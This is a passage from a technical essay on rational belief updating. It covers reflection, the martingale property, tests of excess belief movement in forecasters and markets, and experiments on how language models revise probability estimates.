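Dorst also ran an experiment in which some participants saw strings that had a solution only if a coin landed heads, and others saw strings that had one only if it landed tails. Average confidence in heads ended up at 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second, compared with about 58% and 42% in the model. Other groups drew marbles from urns, where some of the evidence was weak but it was clear how to interpret it, and their opinions diverged much less. Dorst notes that the experiment doesn't show that the participants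 could have foreseen their own drift. It also doesn't show that the drift was rational, since people who trusted a hunch too much could have produced similar averages.

Critics reply that Haley did observe something, if only a feeling that the string looked like a word, and that she should conditionalize on that feeling. Suppose she has it for two-thirds of the words she misses and one-third of the strings without a solution. If she doesn't find a word, her credence should be 0.50 with the feeling and 0.20 without it. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.50 + 5/12 × 0.20 = 0.50, so the drift disappears. Dorst answers that this assumes anyone who can respond to a difference can also detect it with certainty. Haley may be influenced by how the string looks without being sure whether she had the feeling.

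Even if Dorst is right about a single search, a long series of them is harder to defend. He shows that Haley could start at 0.50 on whether more than half of many coins landed heads, yet be almost certain that she will end up almost certain they did. Each search is expected to make her more accurate about the coins, if she forgets each string before she sees the next. But at the start, she wouldn't trust the final result. If she was 90% sure that she would end up at least 90% confident, and trusted that confidence, she should already have been at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 or higher. A forecasting agent that repeatedly searches for arguments in favor of ratification, and deletes its notes after each search, could drift in the same way.

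### Can a bookmaker exploit the drift?

Zollman and Dorst examine a simpler case. A system with credence 0.50 in heads will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but will stay at 0.50 if it lands tails. Its expected later credence is therefore 0.75, which is higher than its current credence. Moving to 0.75 now wouldn't make the two match, because the system would then stay at 0.75 after tails, and its expected later credence would rise to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94. If it keeps updating this way, the two match only if it is certain of heads before the toss. It could also satisfy reflection by ignoring the result and staying at 0.50, but it would lose useful information.

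If the system posts its credences as prices, a bookmaker can buy a contract on heads for 0.50 before the toss. If the later price is 1, he does nothing more and makes 0.50 when the contract pays out. If the later price is still 0.50, he knows the coin landed tails, so he sells the system two contracts on heads at that price. Those contracts pay nothing, so he again makes 0.50 overall.

The system can protect itself by reasoning as the bookmaker does. When it notices that it is about to post 0.50, it can infer that the coin landed tails and post 0 instead. Its later credences are then 1 and 0, which average 0.50, so the violation of reflection disappears as soon as the system acts on its credence. The same thing happens if the bookmaker offers bets one at a time and learns from which ones the system accepts. But if he has to decide on all his offers before the toss, he can't guarantee a profit,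 even if the system never corrects itself.

This defense depends on the system being unsure of its own credence after tails. Zollman and Dorst compare the system with an agent that knows its credence is 0.50. To make sense of that credence, the agent has to start believing that the coin may have landed heads without its noticing, which it had earlier ruled out. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from this agent even if he fixes his offers in advance.

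Zollman and Dorst conclude that a foreseeable drift can last only if something prevents an agent from working out its credences from its own behavior. Random noise could do this: if an agent with a credence of 0.60 sometimes acts as if it were 0.50 or 0.70, the agent can't infer its credence from one action. But with such noise, no bookmaker can be certain of a profit, and Zollman and Dorst leave open how to define a Dutch book for these agents.

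Language models have readout noise, so a model may be unable to infer its credence from a single answer. Its operator can ask the same question a hundred times, average the answers, and compare the average with the results of earlier searches. If the average has been around 0.50 mainly when there was nothing to find, the operator can publish a lower number. Ambiguity might excuse the model's drift, but it's a weaker excuse for an operator that has these records and publishes the model's number unchanged.

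### What Monday's plan leaves open

The system could have planned for both results of the π calculation before doing it. It couldn't have planned in the same way for realizing that abstentions count as votes against, because putting that in the plan would have required already realizing it. Friday's answer can therefore use a consequence of Monday's evidence that Monday's probabilities left out.

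In the fourth-suspect example, Monday's plan could reserve some probability for people the system hadn't thought of, but it couldn't specify which of the original suspects would become less likely if such a person turned up. Once the system knows who the new suspect is and which evidence fits them, it can change the original suspects' probabilities relative to one another.

Haley could write a complete plan in advance, with one credence for strings that look like words and another for strings that don't. But she may not be able to tell which credence applies to the string she sees. If Dorst is right, her later credence can be the correct response to that string even though neither she nor anyone reading her plan could confirm this at the time.

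## What records of successive forecasts show

Someone judging a forecaster from outside usually has less information than Haley did. Suppose a system's log shows forecasts of 0.40, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60, but nobody recorded what the system read between answers or how it planned to respond. The judge can't tell whether any one of those changes was right. With enough logs, though, the judge can test whether the changes were foreseeable, since the martingale property rules out foreseeable changes.

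### Testing whether revisions were foreseeable

Under the martingale property, the expected revision, meaning the later probability p₂ minus the earlier probability p₁, is zero given everything the forecaster now knows. Now take any number x that the forecaster already had before the revision, such as the size of its previous revision or that day's oil price. The revision averages zero whatever x is, so x multiplied by the revision also averages zero:

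E[x × (p₂ − p₁)] = 0

This means that the revision is uncorrelated with anything already known. The judge can choose any x and check.

An obvious choice is p₁ itself. Suppose a system answers 0.80 on a hundred questions and 0.20 on another hundred, and a week later its answers average 0.74 on the first group and 0.26 on the second. The average revision is −0.06 for the high answers and +0.06 for the low ones. If the judge fits a straight line to the revisions against the earlier probabilities, its slope is −0.12 ÷ 0.60 = −0.2. Anyone who knew this slope could have predicted that the system would, on average, move a fifth of the way back toward 0.50, as it would if it had overreacted to something when it first answered. Had the averages moved to 0.86 and 0.14, the slope would be +0.2, a sign of entrenchment or of a slow response to news. The Martingale Score, a measure for language models,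 uses this slope.

The judge should also check whether the revisions average zero, because a system that raised all two hundred answers by 0.05 would have a slope of zero even though the change was foreseeable.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster changes its mind with how much more certain it becomes. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.50 and zero when p is 0 or 1. If a forecaster has the martingale property, its expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in its uncertainty.

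The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p₂ − p₁)² − [p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂)] = (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂).

The forecaster knows 2p₁ − 1 before the revision, so it can serve as the x in the earlier formula, and its product with the revision averages zero. Summing over all the revisions gives the result for a whole series.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and gives a probability, starting at 1/4, that both will land heads.

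| Tosses | Probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. The starting uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, also 3/16, and none is left after the second toss. No single series has a movement of 3/16. The equality holds only on average, so the judge needs many series.

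This result holds for any kind of evidence, as long as the forecaster ends up certain. If the observer saw both tosses at once, their probability would jump from 1/4 to 1 a quarter of the time and fall to 0 otherwise. The expected movement would be 1/4 × 9/16 + 3/4 × 1/16, which is again 3/16. The judge can therefore use the same test whether they read a log daily or weekly.

In the treaty example, the system answers 0.40 on Monday, so its starting uncertainty is 0.24. The table compares four ways of answering on Friday, all of which average 0.40, so none involves a foreseeable drift from Monday's answer. The last step is from Friday's answer to 1 if parliament ratifies or 0 if it doesn't, calculated using Monday's probabilities for each result.

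| Friday's answer after approval / after refusal | Movement, Monday to Friday | Movement, Friday to outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 / 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 / 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Total movement is below 0.24 for the system that reacts too little and above 0.24 for the system that reacts too much. The judge can detect either problem only by including the outcome, because from Monday to Friday each row's movement equals its fall in uncertainty.

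The frozen system passes even with the outcome included. Its log is identical to that of a system that received no news of the vote, and missing news doesn't violate the martingale property. Augenblick and Rabin consider this a reasonable feature of their test when a forecaster could easily have missed the news. It's a serious gap for someone choosing between forecasting systems, because the frozen system's expected accuracy is much lower than that of a system that conditionalizes.

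Under the formula, excess movement is positive when probabilities above 0.50 tend to fall and those below 0.50 tend to rise, which also produces a negative slope. In the example with the slope of −0.2, the excess is 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 per revision. A revision that starts at 0.50 has zero excess wherever it ends, so, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, a forecaster who moved from 1/2 to 3/4 every time would pass the test.

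Augenblick and Rabin also simulated forecasters with known faults, using 100 series at a time. Their test detected overreaction in 62% of trials and underreaction in 63%, whereas a test for correlation between successive revisions detected each in only 14%. Some simulated forecasters started at 0.60 when 0.50 was correct but otherwise updated properly. Augenblick and Rabin's test flagged these in 6% of trials, barely above its false-alarm rate, while checking whether the revisions averaged zero flagged them in 52%.

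### Rejecting a single series

If a forecaster has the martingale property and starts at a probability of 0.50, expected movement is at most 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so very large movement must be rare. If it exceeded 5 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. A judge who sees movement above 5 in a single series can therefore reject the martingale property at the usual 95% confidence level.

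Augenblick and Rabin reduce this cutoff to 2.69 by also limiting how much movement can vary between series. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, but they haven't proved that. For a treaty forecast that starts at 0.40, the method behind the 2.69 figure gives a cutoff of about 2.64. Each move between 0.40 and 0.70 adds 0.09 to the total movement, so the system would have to make thirty such moves before the judge could reject its record on this basis. The four forecasts at the start of this section, 0.40, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60, have a total movement of 0.125.

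A single series of forecasts can't be faulted for having too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose he has a 50% chance of getting through the hundred-day campaign without one. If he makes no gaffe, an ideal forecaster's probability that he wins rises from 0.50 to 1 in a hundred tiny steps, with a total movement of about 0.003. If he makes one, the probability drops to zero, and the total movement averages about 0.50. The overall average is therefore still 0.25, but half the time a forecaster who has done nothing wrong will record a hundred increases in a row and almost no total movement.

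With many series, the judge can test whether the average excess per revision is zero by comparing it with its standard error. A large number of revisions isn't enough to make this test reliable. The politician's hundred upward revisions would look like a hundred pieces of evidence against the forecaster, but they all come from one campaign without a gaffe. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use the test only when total movement across the data is at least 3.

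### People, algorithms and markets

Augenblick and Rabin first applied their test to data from a geopolitical forecasting project that ran from 2011 to 2014. They had 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 volunteers on 291 events, and added the outcome to the end of each series. Movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. If random error in the reported numbers caused the whole excess, a forecaster who thought an event was 50% likely would have reported figures with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin consider errors that large implausible for people.

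Individuals' excess movement also tended to persist. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. An evaluator could therefore use a forecaster's earlier record to predict how much that forecaster will overrevise later.

In such data, the number of events matters more than the number of people. Suppose a treaty has an even chance of ratification and each of a thousand forecasters receives a separate tip that is right 75% of the time. Each should move from 0.50 to 0.75 or 0.25. If parliament ratifies the treaty, about 750 of them will have moved up, and their average will be 0.625. Everyone revised correctly, and the average rose only because this one treaty was ratified. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by treating forecasts on the same event as related when they calculated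 their margin of error. A thousand runs of a language model on one question would need the same adjustment.

Augenblick and Rabin next tested Fangraphs, a baseball website whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. The estimate is based on how often teams in similar situations won over about the previous ten years. Over 11,753 games, the estimates moved 7% less than their uncertainty fell. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the game may have changed. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the algorithm would still give them 90%, and its estimates would move too little on the way to the result.

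They also explain how an algorithm of this kind can fail while being well calibrated, meaning that teams given a 75% chance win 75% of the time. Suppose teams that take a 2–0 lead always win, but teams that lead 2–1 win only 75% of the time overall. An algorithm that uses only the current score will drop from 100% to 75% when the opponent scores. Each number matches the historical frequency for its score, but anyone who remembers the 2–0 lead can foresee that the probability will go back up. A forecasting agent that answers from the latest news and discards its notes could have the same fault.

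Augenblick and Rabin's last records came from Betfair, a market where people bet against each other on sports. They treated prices from 286,257 events as probabilities and found 4.6% too much movement. When they removed very small trades, the excess fell to 1.2%. Results ranged from 1% too little movement in basketball to 16% too much in American football.

Caprini (2022), in *Analysis of Excess Movement in nflfastR's Win Probability Prediction Streams*, gives the same three main figures from a 2020 version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Caprini also tested two more sports models, and the last two rows show the results.

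| Record | Events | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical forecasters | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs (baseball) | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Betfair prices | 286,257 | 1.046 |
| nflfastR (American football) | 262 | 0.960 |
| MLB.com (baseball) | 500 | 0.994 |

Caprini found no statistically significant deviation in either model and suggests that both do better than the forecasters, algorithm and market in the original study. The evidence for this is weak because the samples are small. The margins of error run from about 0.85 to 1.07 for nflfastR's ratio and about 0.92 to 1.07 for MLB.com's, so either model could deviate as much as Fangraphs does.

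In large samples, statistical significance is just as poor a guide to the size of a fault. Betfair's deviation was more than four times as many standard errors from zero as the forecasters', but the forecasters' excess was proportionally far larger. An operator with millions of logged probabilities will almost certainly find a statistically significant violation, and should check the ratio before worrying about it.

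The Betfair result also matters for AI systems that can see market prices. ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for AI forecasters, gives them the current price on some of its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. These scores measure accuracy, not revisions. But a system that repeated the market price every day would show almost no excess movement if the market had almost none, even if the system couldn't interpret news.

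### Small steps and accuracy

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the same forecasting project. They measured how often people changed their probabilities, how often they re-entered the same number and how large their changes were on average. For example, someone who goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has an average change of 28 percentage points. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

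Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made small changes were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, which left them with less to correct. They also found that people who made frequent changes looked at more information and improved over time. A developer who made a system's revisions smaller without improving its first forecasts would get a system that corrects its bad forecasts too slowly.

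An experiment described in Scientific American provides better evidence that the way people revise their forecasts can affect accuracy. Researchers gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in prediction. The trained group then made smaller, more frequent changes and more accurate forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues' analysis suggests that the smaller changes explain part of the gain in accuracy. However, the researchers assigned people to training and not to a size of revision, so the training may have led to smaller changes and improved accuracy separately.

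For a forecaster with the martingale property, expected movement is the same whether news arrives in one piece or ten, but the movement test can mislead when applied to a single series of small steps. Going from 0.40 to 0.70 in one step produces a movement of 0.09, while ten steps of 0.03 produce only 0.009. The forecaster can't know in advance that all ten steps will go up, so expected movement also includes the series in which some steps go back down. If a forecaster's small steps usually continue in the direction of the first one across many questions, it is reacting to news too slowly.

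How people err in updating their beliefs can depend on the kind of question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave participants the same signals for two tasks. Participants underreacted when they judged an underlying state, such as how good a company is, but overreacted when they revised forecasts of future outcomes, such as its next results. If a judge combined both kinds of answers, the errors could cancel out and the record could pass the test. The judge should therefore test each kind of question separately.

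### Temperatures and other quantities

Weather services revise their forecasts for the same day many times, but many of these forecasts are expected values, such as Saturday's temperature, rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is suspicious by itself. A forecast that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times would be astonishing if the outcome had to be 0 or 1, but such small changes might be normal if the outcome could be a million or minus a million.

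The judge therefore also needs the forecaster's stated uncertainty. When a forecast is an expected value, the squared changes in it should add up, on average, to the fall in variance. Suppose a service's temperature forecast for Saturday has a standard deviation of 4 degrees on Monday and 2 degrees on Friday. The variance falls from 16 to 4, so the squared changes should add up to 12 on average, as they would with four daily changes of about 1.7 degrees each. If the total averages 20 over many weeks, the forecasts change too much for their stated uncertainty. The service can make this comparison whether it uses a physical simulation of the atmosphere or a neural network trained on past weather.

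A sum of 20 could also mean that the service understated its uncertainty on Monday. Telling this apart from overreaction requires the actual temperatures. Tracy, Clements and Rich (2024) found that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty declines as the date approaches, as Bayesian learning predicts. But forecasters whose uncertainty declines this way could still fail the test by changing their central forecasts far too much or hardly at all.

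### Molavi's theorem

All of these tests assume that the martingale property follows from conditionalizing alone, but it also requires the forecaster to be right about how often each kind of evidence will turn up. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2021, revised 2024), Molavi works out what remains testable without assuming that the forecaster is right about those frequencies.

Molavi imagines an analyst who can see, without error, the starting credences of a large group of people and the distribution of their later credences, but who doesn't know what evidence they expected to receive. Molavi proves that, when the list of possibilities is finite, this record is consistent with Bayesian updating if and only if the average later credence gives no weight to any possibility that had zero probability at the start. If every possibility started above zero, any later credences are consistent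 with Bayesian updating.

In his example, everyone starts at 0.50. A quarter of them later move to 0.80 and the rest become certain, so the average rises to 0.95 and nobody's credence falls. Their credences may still satisfy the martingale property, although this looks like a blatant violation. Suppose these people had expected the following three possible reports.

| Report | Initial probability that the claim is true and this report arrives | Initial probability that the claim is false and this report arrives | Credence after the report |
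|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.80 |
| Conclusive | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0.4375 | 0 |

Each later credence follows from the table by conditionalization. For instance, 0.25 ÷ 0.3125 = 0.80. Their expected later credence was 0.3125 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.50, so the martingale property held by their own expectations. The report that would have lowered their credence to 0 never arrived. They were wrong about what evidence to expect, but they updated correctly on each report they received.

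The judge can rule out more records by assuming more about what the forecaster expected.

| Assumption about the forecaster | Records consistent with Bayesian updating |
|---|---|
| It gave some probability to every report that can arrive | Any, unless a possibility rises from zero |
| It also expected no reports other than those that can arrive | Those in which the starting probability lies between the lowest and highest later ones |
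| It was also right about how often each report would arrive | Those in which the later probabilities average the starting one |

Molavi credits the result in the second row to Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv. It closely resembles van Fraassen's principle about the range of one's possible later opinions. Molavi's example fails this condition because 0.50 isn't between 0.80 and 1. The third row is the martingale property.

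This is a strong result about what can be proved from a log alone, but it becomes a less believable excuse each time a forecaster uses it. Someone who expected fatal news about one treaty and didn't get any may have been unlucky, but a system that expects fatal news on a thousand questions, never gets it and still expects it on the next one has failed to learn from its record. The theorem doesn't rule out this failure because it covers only one revision and places no limits on what evidence the forecaster expects.

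Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, argue for limits on how freely an analyst can explain away violations in this way. They require a plausible reason for the forecaster's unusual expectations, namely that it doesn't fully trust its source. Suppose a monitoring service says it flags 90% of treaties that parliaments go on to ratify and 10% of the others. A system that puts the chance of ratification at 0.50 and believes this claim should move to 0.90 when the service flags a treaty. If the system thinks there is an even chance that the service actually flags half of all treaties at random, it should expect a flag for 70% of ratified treaties and 30% of the others, so it should move only to 0.70. The smaller move is correct for a system with those doubts, though it looks like underreaction.

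Experimenters can test a consequence of Noor and Yang's explanation. Suppose the service instead says that it flags 9% of successful treaties and 1% of the others. The ratio is still nine to one, so a system that trusts the service should again move to 0.90. The doubtful system now considers a flag much more likely if the service flags at random than if its claim is true, so it should move only to about 0.54. A system that is just slow to update would have no reason to treat the two services differently. An experimenter could give a language model both descriptions and compare its answers, but someone with only the model's log could not.

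Laboratory experiments have also found people who behave like those in Molavi's example. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2025) asked participants to update when more than one process could have produced the data. Participants most commonly relied entirely on the process that best fitted the data, and their errors in weighing the processes often made them more certain no matter which data they saw. An analyst would find this error harder to identify in a company's forecasting log, because they wouldn't know what other data the forecaster could have seen.

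### Finding the cause of a failed test

If chance is an unlikely explanation for a failed test, at least one of the judge's assumptions must be wrong. The forecaster may have conditionalized but misjudged what evidence to expect, or it may have responded to the evidence incorrectly. The numbers also may not have been probabilities for a single fixed claim. In *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020), a critic raised this possibility about an election model, arguing that its publishers should either allow for events that might change the race before election day or explain that their figures described an election held today. A candidate with a large lead in July might have a 95% chance in an election held that day and an 80% chance in November. Daily figures for an election held that day can drift back toward 50% as the race tightens, even if the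 model responds to polls correctly.

Even when the forecaster did respond incorrectly, too much or too little movement in its forecasts can have several explanations. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, overreacting to new evidence and giving too little weight to earlier evidence both produce excess movement. Overreaction makes the forecaster more certain than the evidence justifies, while neglecting earlier evidence makes it less certain. To tell which error occurred, the judge would have to know what an ideal forecaster would have said given the same evidence, and a log doesn't include that.

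A failure also doesn't show which answer to change. For the system whose answers of 0.80 fell to an average of 0.74 a week later, the first answers were too high if 74 of the 100 events happened, and the operator can improve similar forecasts by publishing 0.74 from the start. If 80 happened, the first answers were well calibrated, and the system made its forecasts worse during the week.

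## Experiments on language models that revise a probability

A log of forecasts usually omits what the forecaster read, and it can't show how the forecaster would have answered after reading something else. With a language model, experimenters can record the first and test the second. They can ask the model the same question with and without a piece of news, hide its earlier answer, or calculate the probability it assigns to each possible reply. Some experiments track a model's beliefs while it reasons, some test its response to news, and others show it one of its earlier answers. A model could do well in one kind of experiment and badly in another.

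### Entrenchment during reasoning

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models move further toward their initial opinions as they reason. It used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, decisions about whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, and posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state a firm opinion and invite counterarguments. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. Each one either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself.

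In this study, a judge model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief expressed there from 0 to 1. The models being studied did not state these numbers themselves. The Martingale Score is the slope of the revisions against the prior beliefs, so a positive score indicates entrenchment.

With six models, three prompts and three subjects, there were 54 chain-of-thought setups, and 51 had positive scores.

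| Subject | Average score, chain of thought | Positive scores, chain of thought | Positive scores, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

He and colleagues give a higher average for paper review, 0.086, which matches the table only if one ignores the minus signs.

These scores are for one step of reasoning. At the forecasting average of 0.037, beliefs of 0.80 on one question and 0.20 on another would be about 0.02 further apart after one more step. If every step had the same slope, ten steps would widen the gap from 0.60 to about 0.86.

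The prompt affected entrenchment in forecasting. Scores averaged about 0.06 with a prompt to keep to the initial view, 0.03 with no special prompt and 0.02 with a prompt to think critically. In paper review, however, the only three negative scores came with the prompt to keep to the initial view. None of the forecasting debates had a score significantly different from zero, but one was as low as −0.09, so these estimates may be too noisy to reveal a moderate slope.

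Random errors by the judge can't explain the positive scores. If the judge reads one step too high, its next reading will usually be lower, which pushes the slope down. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, which corrects for this kind of noise, finds overreaction instead. A systematic error is harder to rule out. People often open an argument cautiously and finish with a firm conclusion, and a model that has learned to write this way could sound more certain at the end without having changed the probability it would give if asked. Two human raters' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, but the raters could have been responding to the same style.

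Across the forecasting setups, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores, which is some evidence of a real fault. A forecaster who answers 0.50 every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and those near 0.04 did worse. If the models had only been correcting initial answers that were too close to 0.50, one would expect more movement to go with better forecasts.

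He and colleagues describe this as a causal effect of entrenchment on accuracy, but their evidence is a correlation across setups, and a prompt that increases entrenchment could also harm accuracy in some other way. They found no such correlation for paper review. All six models date from before 2026, and they did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in current systems.

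### Repeated answers to one question

Earlier research tested language models on sequences they had generated themselves. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Falck, Wang and Holmes reported in 2024 that language models violated the martingale property on artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers. They concluded that one can't regard these models as Bayesian in general.

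Kim and colleagues moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed a model to answer the same question repeatedly, writing one letter per line. Before each line, they calculated the exact probability the model gave to every option.

Suppose the model first gives option A a probability of 0.60. If it would give A 0.70 after writing A and 0.45 after writing anything else, its average next probability is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, so there is no foreseeable drift. If it would instead give A 0.80 and 0.50, the average would be 0.68, and the model would drift toward A just by reading its own answers.

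This design rules out an explanation for drifting probabilities that Molavi's theorem allows, which is that the forecaster was only wrong about what evidence to expect. Here, the only new evidence is the model's own answers, and its probabilities determine how often each answer appears.

The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, drifted at first. In the Llama example that Kim and colleagues plot, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it, since the model could overreact to individual answers in ways that cancel out.

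The settled probabilities could also be much worse than the initial ones. On a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues used the frequencies in its sequences of answers. The instructions include a sample sequence of mixed letters to show the format. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models used it only for the format, but the fall in accuracy raises the possibility that Llama also copied the mix of letters.

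Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt before the sequence began reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. However, calibration worsened, with the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rising from 0.13 to 0.20.

Kim and colleagues also trained the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. This amounts to applying the reflection principle on the assumption that the later answers deserve trust, though the training never compares those answers with the truth.

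### Responding to news

A model that keeps its beliefs steady while it reasons could still respond badly to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news items published after the question opened, making 1,613 pairs. A model answered each question as of its opening date, then again as of the news item's date with a snippet of the news in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's answer with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast between the same dates.

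Yuan and colleagues tested three small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the three ordinary models these were built on. They conclude that the models often moved in the right direction but far too little. However, when the models gave probabilities, the best one matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in only 35% of cases. Every model's probabilities were also further from the crowd's after the news than before.

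The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model matched the crowd 49% of the time when Yuan and colleagues asked it only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone, compared with 34% when they calculated the direction from two stated probabilities. When they gave the model every news item since the question opened, instead of only the latest, the 49% figure fell to 44%.

The answer scale partly explains the poor result. The models answered in whole numbers from 1 to 10, while the crowd's forecast could move by a single percentage point, and Yuan and colleagues counted any change as a movement. If the crowd went from 0.62 to 0.63, a model could match it only by moving a full step on its own scale, and a model that sensibly repeated its answer was counted as wrong.

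The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare. Yuan and colleagues convert the crowd's probability with a formula that leaves 0.50 unchanged but turns 1 into 0.73, so a crowd that moved from 0.50 to 1 counts as moving by 0.23. The formula usually makes the crowd's moves look smaller, so it probably doesn't explain why the models seemed too slow. But it could make a model that changed by the same amount as the crowd appear to have overreacted.

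### A crowd as the standard

Yuan and colleagues use the crowd because the outcome doesn't reveal what the right probability was at the time. A model that gave a treaty a 0.30 chance of ratification in March may have been right even if parliament ratified it in June. A large crowd also averages out individual mistakes, and Metaculus forecasts have been fairly well calibrated.

But the crowd's forecast reflected everything that happened between the two dates, whereas the model saw only one snippet. Suppose the crowd moved from 0.40 to 0.70 because a committee approved the treaty and two parties then endorsed it. A model that read only about one endorsement might be right to move to 0.50, but this would count as too small a revision in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. Giving the model all the snippets partly answers this objection, but Metaculus users could also read whole articles and each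 other's comments.

A crowd's average forecast can also move too little. In the earlier example of a thousand forecasters with separate tips, everyone revised correctly, but the average rose only from 0.50 to 0.625. Someone who had seen all thousand tips would have been almost certain. A model that combined many people's information as well as possible should therefore sometimes move further than the crowd.

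With enough questions, comparing the Brier scores of the first and second answers would show whether the news made the forecasts more accurate, though not whether any single revision was right. This would take more questions than a comparison with the crowd, because individual outcomes depend so much on chance.

### A task with a known right answer

Researchers don't have to rely on a crowd if they design a task in which probability theory determines the right response. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied an assistant that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. The assistant has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. An ideal Bayesian can calculate the best recommendation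 from the user's earlier choices.

Before either kind of training, Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, agreed with the ideal Bayesian about a third of the time, which is close to chance. After training on the users' actual choices, it agreed 69% of the time. A copy trained on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations, including its mistakes, agreed 84% of the time. One plausible reason is that nobody can infer a user's preferences from one or two choices, so training on the true answer in an early round often rewards a lucky guess, while training on the Bayesian's recommendation rewards the answer that the evidence supports.

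The measure favors the copy that learned to imitate the Bayesian, but other results suggest that this copy learned more than a list of answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as Bayes' rule requires. When the copy trained on the Bayesian's recommendations was wrong, it gave average probabilities of 52% to the Bayesian's second choice and 17% to the Bayesian's last choice. For the copy trained on true answers, the figures were 48% and 26%.

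The experiment shows that training can teach a small model to revise its probabilities properly when someone can calculate the right revisions, but nobody can calculate them for a treaty vote.

### Seeing an earlier answer

Most of these tests didn't measure whether a model would answer differently if it could see its earlier answer. Psychologists can't easily test this with people, who tend to remember what they said, but Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, could hide a language model's earlier answer from it completely.

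Kumaran and colleagues ran their main test on Gemma 3 12B. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two possible replies. A second prompt showed the model either its first answer or a pair of x's in its place. The prompt also included an answer attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This answer agreed with the first one, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its answers. They tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

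Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer.

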